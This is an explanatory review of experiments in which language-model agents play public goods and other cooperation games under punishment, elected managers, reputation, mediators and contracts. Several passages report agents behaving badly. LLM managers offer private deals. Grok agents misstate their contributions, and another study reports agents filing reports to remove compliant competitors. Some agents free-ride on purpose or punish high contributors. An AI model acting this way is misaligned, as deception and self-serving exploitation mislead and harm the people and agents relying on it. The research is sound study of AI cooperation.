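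In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment, adapting an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, each member could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a personal reputation.

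| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
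| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. With almost no punishment, Llama contributed as much as people did. GPT-4o almost never punished, yet nearly all its agents chose the group with sanctions and contributed well over half of their tokens. The o3-mini model with medium reasoning always chose that group too, but contributed only 11.1.

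The preference for rewards preserves the group's tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, whereas one token of punishment destroys four, including the one spent. But rewards are a weaker incentive. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens leaves an agent about 15.4 tokens worse off, after counting its share of the pot. To make a full contribution worthwhile, the other members must give a contributor about 15 tokens more than they give a free rider, or spend about 5 tokens punishing the free rider. Agents that exchange rewards out of politeness, regardless of what the others contributed, provide no incentive to contribute.

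The five variants of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the four other models. One o1-mini agent wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning only once. The main patterns persisted when they changed the game's parameters and the prompt for Llama and o1-mini.

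Agents may also punish the wrong players. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in the four-player game. At three of the middle sizes, players that contributed more received more punishment, but the largest model punished low contributors. Among people, free riders may retaliate against those who punished them, but Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. At two of the sizes, the tendency to punish high contributors was already strong in the first round. Teo considers these results tentative because they changed substantially with the wording of the prompt.

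Ye and Steinhardt found a similar problem with reports, which some agents used to remove compliant competitors.

### Whether punishment changes what agents do

In Teo's experiment, agents at every model size contributed less when they had the option to punish. In the last round, they contributed between 8.0 and 15.6 tokens without punishment and between 7.5 and 13.6 with it. The reduction ranged from 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas people contributed about 12 tokens more when they could punish each other.

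Agents could punish at the usual rate, giving up one token to take three from another agent. But they may not have known this when they decided how much to contribute. In the human experiments, players know before they contribute that others can punish them afterwards. The contribution prompts that Teo prints describe the pot, the number of rounds and what the others will see, but do not mention punishment. The punishment option appears only in a separate prompt, after the agents have contributed. A threat cannot deter an agent that does not know about it, so the result is weak evidence about how these models respond to the threat of punishment.

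The models' contributions stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, while people's contributions in the human experiments fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, so punishment had less decline to prevent. Another difference is that Teo's program recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so it may have missed some punishment. Teo attributes the lower contributions to the economic cost of the sanction, because renaming it a "fee" or "deduction" had no consistent effect. But an agent that has not heard of the sanction cannot take this cost into account in advance.

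In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a manager the power to punish and told the agents about it. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager saw what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own payoff on punishments and another 10 on rewards, and each token lowered or raised another agent's payoff by 3. Depending on the condition, the manager was permanent, rotated every round or elected every five rounds. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

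Cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one in groups of Grok agents, and from 0% to between 56% and 76% in groups of Qwen agents. But in this comparison, only the groups with managers could talk. In a separate test without managers, talking alone raised cooperation to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen. This leaves about 5 percentage points attributable to the manager for Grok, and between −6 and 14 for Qwen. The percentages also overstate how much the agents gave, because Seyedin and colleagues count any positive contribution as cooperation. The Qwen agents with 62% cooperation contributed an average of only 5.7 of their 20 tokens.

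A better test of the manager comes from groups that combined five of the six models. These groups could always talk. With an elected manager, they all reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, the one group that excluded Qwen stayed at 99.5%, while the other five fell to 80.5–90%. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, these two agents' contributions declined towards zero by the last round. A manager therefore seems to help when a group contains agents that otherwise contribute little. But Seyedin and colleagues ran each group without a manager only twice and did not estimate how much the results vary by chance.

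In six further pairings, a permanent manager from one model led four workers from another. None of the managers spent anything on punishments or rewards, yet Qwen workers cooperated in 91–95% of cases. An effective threat of punishment could explain this, but so could persuasive messages from the manager.

The elections did little to control the managers. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. When the position paid 5 tokens a round, the number of models that offered private deals rose from two to five. An agreement that gives one agent the power to punish therefore needs a better check on that agent than a regular vote. Agents broke their promises slightly more often when punishment was anonymous. For example, the share of Grok's messages that misstated what it would contribute rose from 0% to 4.3%.

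In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman tested penalties of different sizes on programs that learn by trial and error and do not use language. Five of these programs take units of a shared resource, which grows back more slowly when little is left. A sixth program, the regulator, limits how much each may take, and the system fines those that exceed the limit. The researchers fixed the fine multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and ran each version ten times.

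The programs generally consumed more in total with fine multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1, because they did not exhaust the resource as quickly. Cheang and colleagues suggest that larger fines give the programs a clearer signal to learn from. Ordinary deterrence may also explain the result. If the fine equals the multiplier times the excess consumption, a multiplier of 0.5 lets a violator keep half of its gain, and a multiplier of 1 only cancels the gain. The experiment tested no multiplier above 3 and its fines were always accurate, so it provides no evidence that harsh fines are best when some fines are imposed by mistake.

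### Comparing punishment with other ways to enforce a rule

None of these experiments shows whether agents would do better with another kind of enforcement. *CoopEval* compares four kinds: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested them in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and two other games in which self-interest leads to a worse result for everyone. In the trust game, one player can invest with another that may keep all the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

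The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and tested the models in every possible combination.

- With repetition, the same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, agents meet new partners every round and see the partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
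- With a mediator, agents can hand their decision to a third party, which chooses their actions according to how many have done so.
- With a contract, agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

For the last two, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and a vote selected one. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens in a simulated population where models that earn more become more common.

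| | All combinations of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition and reputation rely on agents withdrawing cooperation, while a contract works like an automatic penalty clause with compensation. Contracts were the most effective, which is consistent with the experiment by Wyse and colleagues, where only contracts written as code clearly helped. It is unclear whether repetition or mediation worked better, because their results vary by about ±0.14 and ±0.08 respectively. The benchmark did not include costly punishment, so it provides no comparison between a punishment stage and a contract.

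Reputation did poorly because agents gained little from a good record. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so they did punish violations. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which gave agents little reason to protect a good record. More information made this worse, although in theory it should help agents tell a justified punishment from a violation.

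Raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made no clear difference to cooperation in the repeated game. This is consistent with the theory, because in the version of the prisoner's dilemma used for this test, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round (the discount factor) is at least 50%. All the values the researchers tested were above that threshold.

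Contracts depend on at least one agent making a good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, where the players have different roles, the share was 50% to 67% for most models and 83% for Claude. When some proposals were weak, the agents often voted for a better one.

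The gains from contracts were also unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. So a principal can still do badly under an enforceable contract if its agent negotiates poorly.

### Which findings may change with newer models

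The most recent models in *CoopEval* date from 2025. The experiments on deliberation, on the choice between groups and on managers used models at least as old. All are now well behind the best models, and some results seem to depend on the model's generation.

How much agents cooperate without enforcement varies by model. In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models often contributed little, while other models contributed more. In *CoopEval*, the newer models nearly always defected in single-round games with no mechanism, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in three of the four games. It was also one of the most reliable cooperators in the experiment with managers, so its willingness to contribute without punishment may be a poor guide to what newer agents will do.

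Newer agents may also be more sensitive to whether a threat is credible. The models in Teo's main experiment cooperated as usual in the last round, even when told in the prompt that it was the last. Teo contrasts this with a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, in which more capable models defected at the end of a game of known length. A threat of costly punishment in the last round is not credible to such an agent, which may then violate the rule in that round. An agreement that relied on costly punishment would therefore need an automatic penalty or an uncertain end date.

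The advantage of contracts is more likely to carry over. The agents in *CoopEval* mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what they expected the others to do, and cooperation rose when the more successful models became more common. Agents that are better at pursuing their own payoff should respond at least as strongly to a penalty they cannot avoid. They should also be better at finding violations the contract does not cover. The games could not test this because they gave agents only a few actions and recorded every one correctly.
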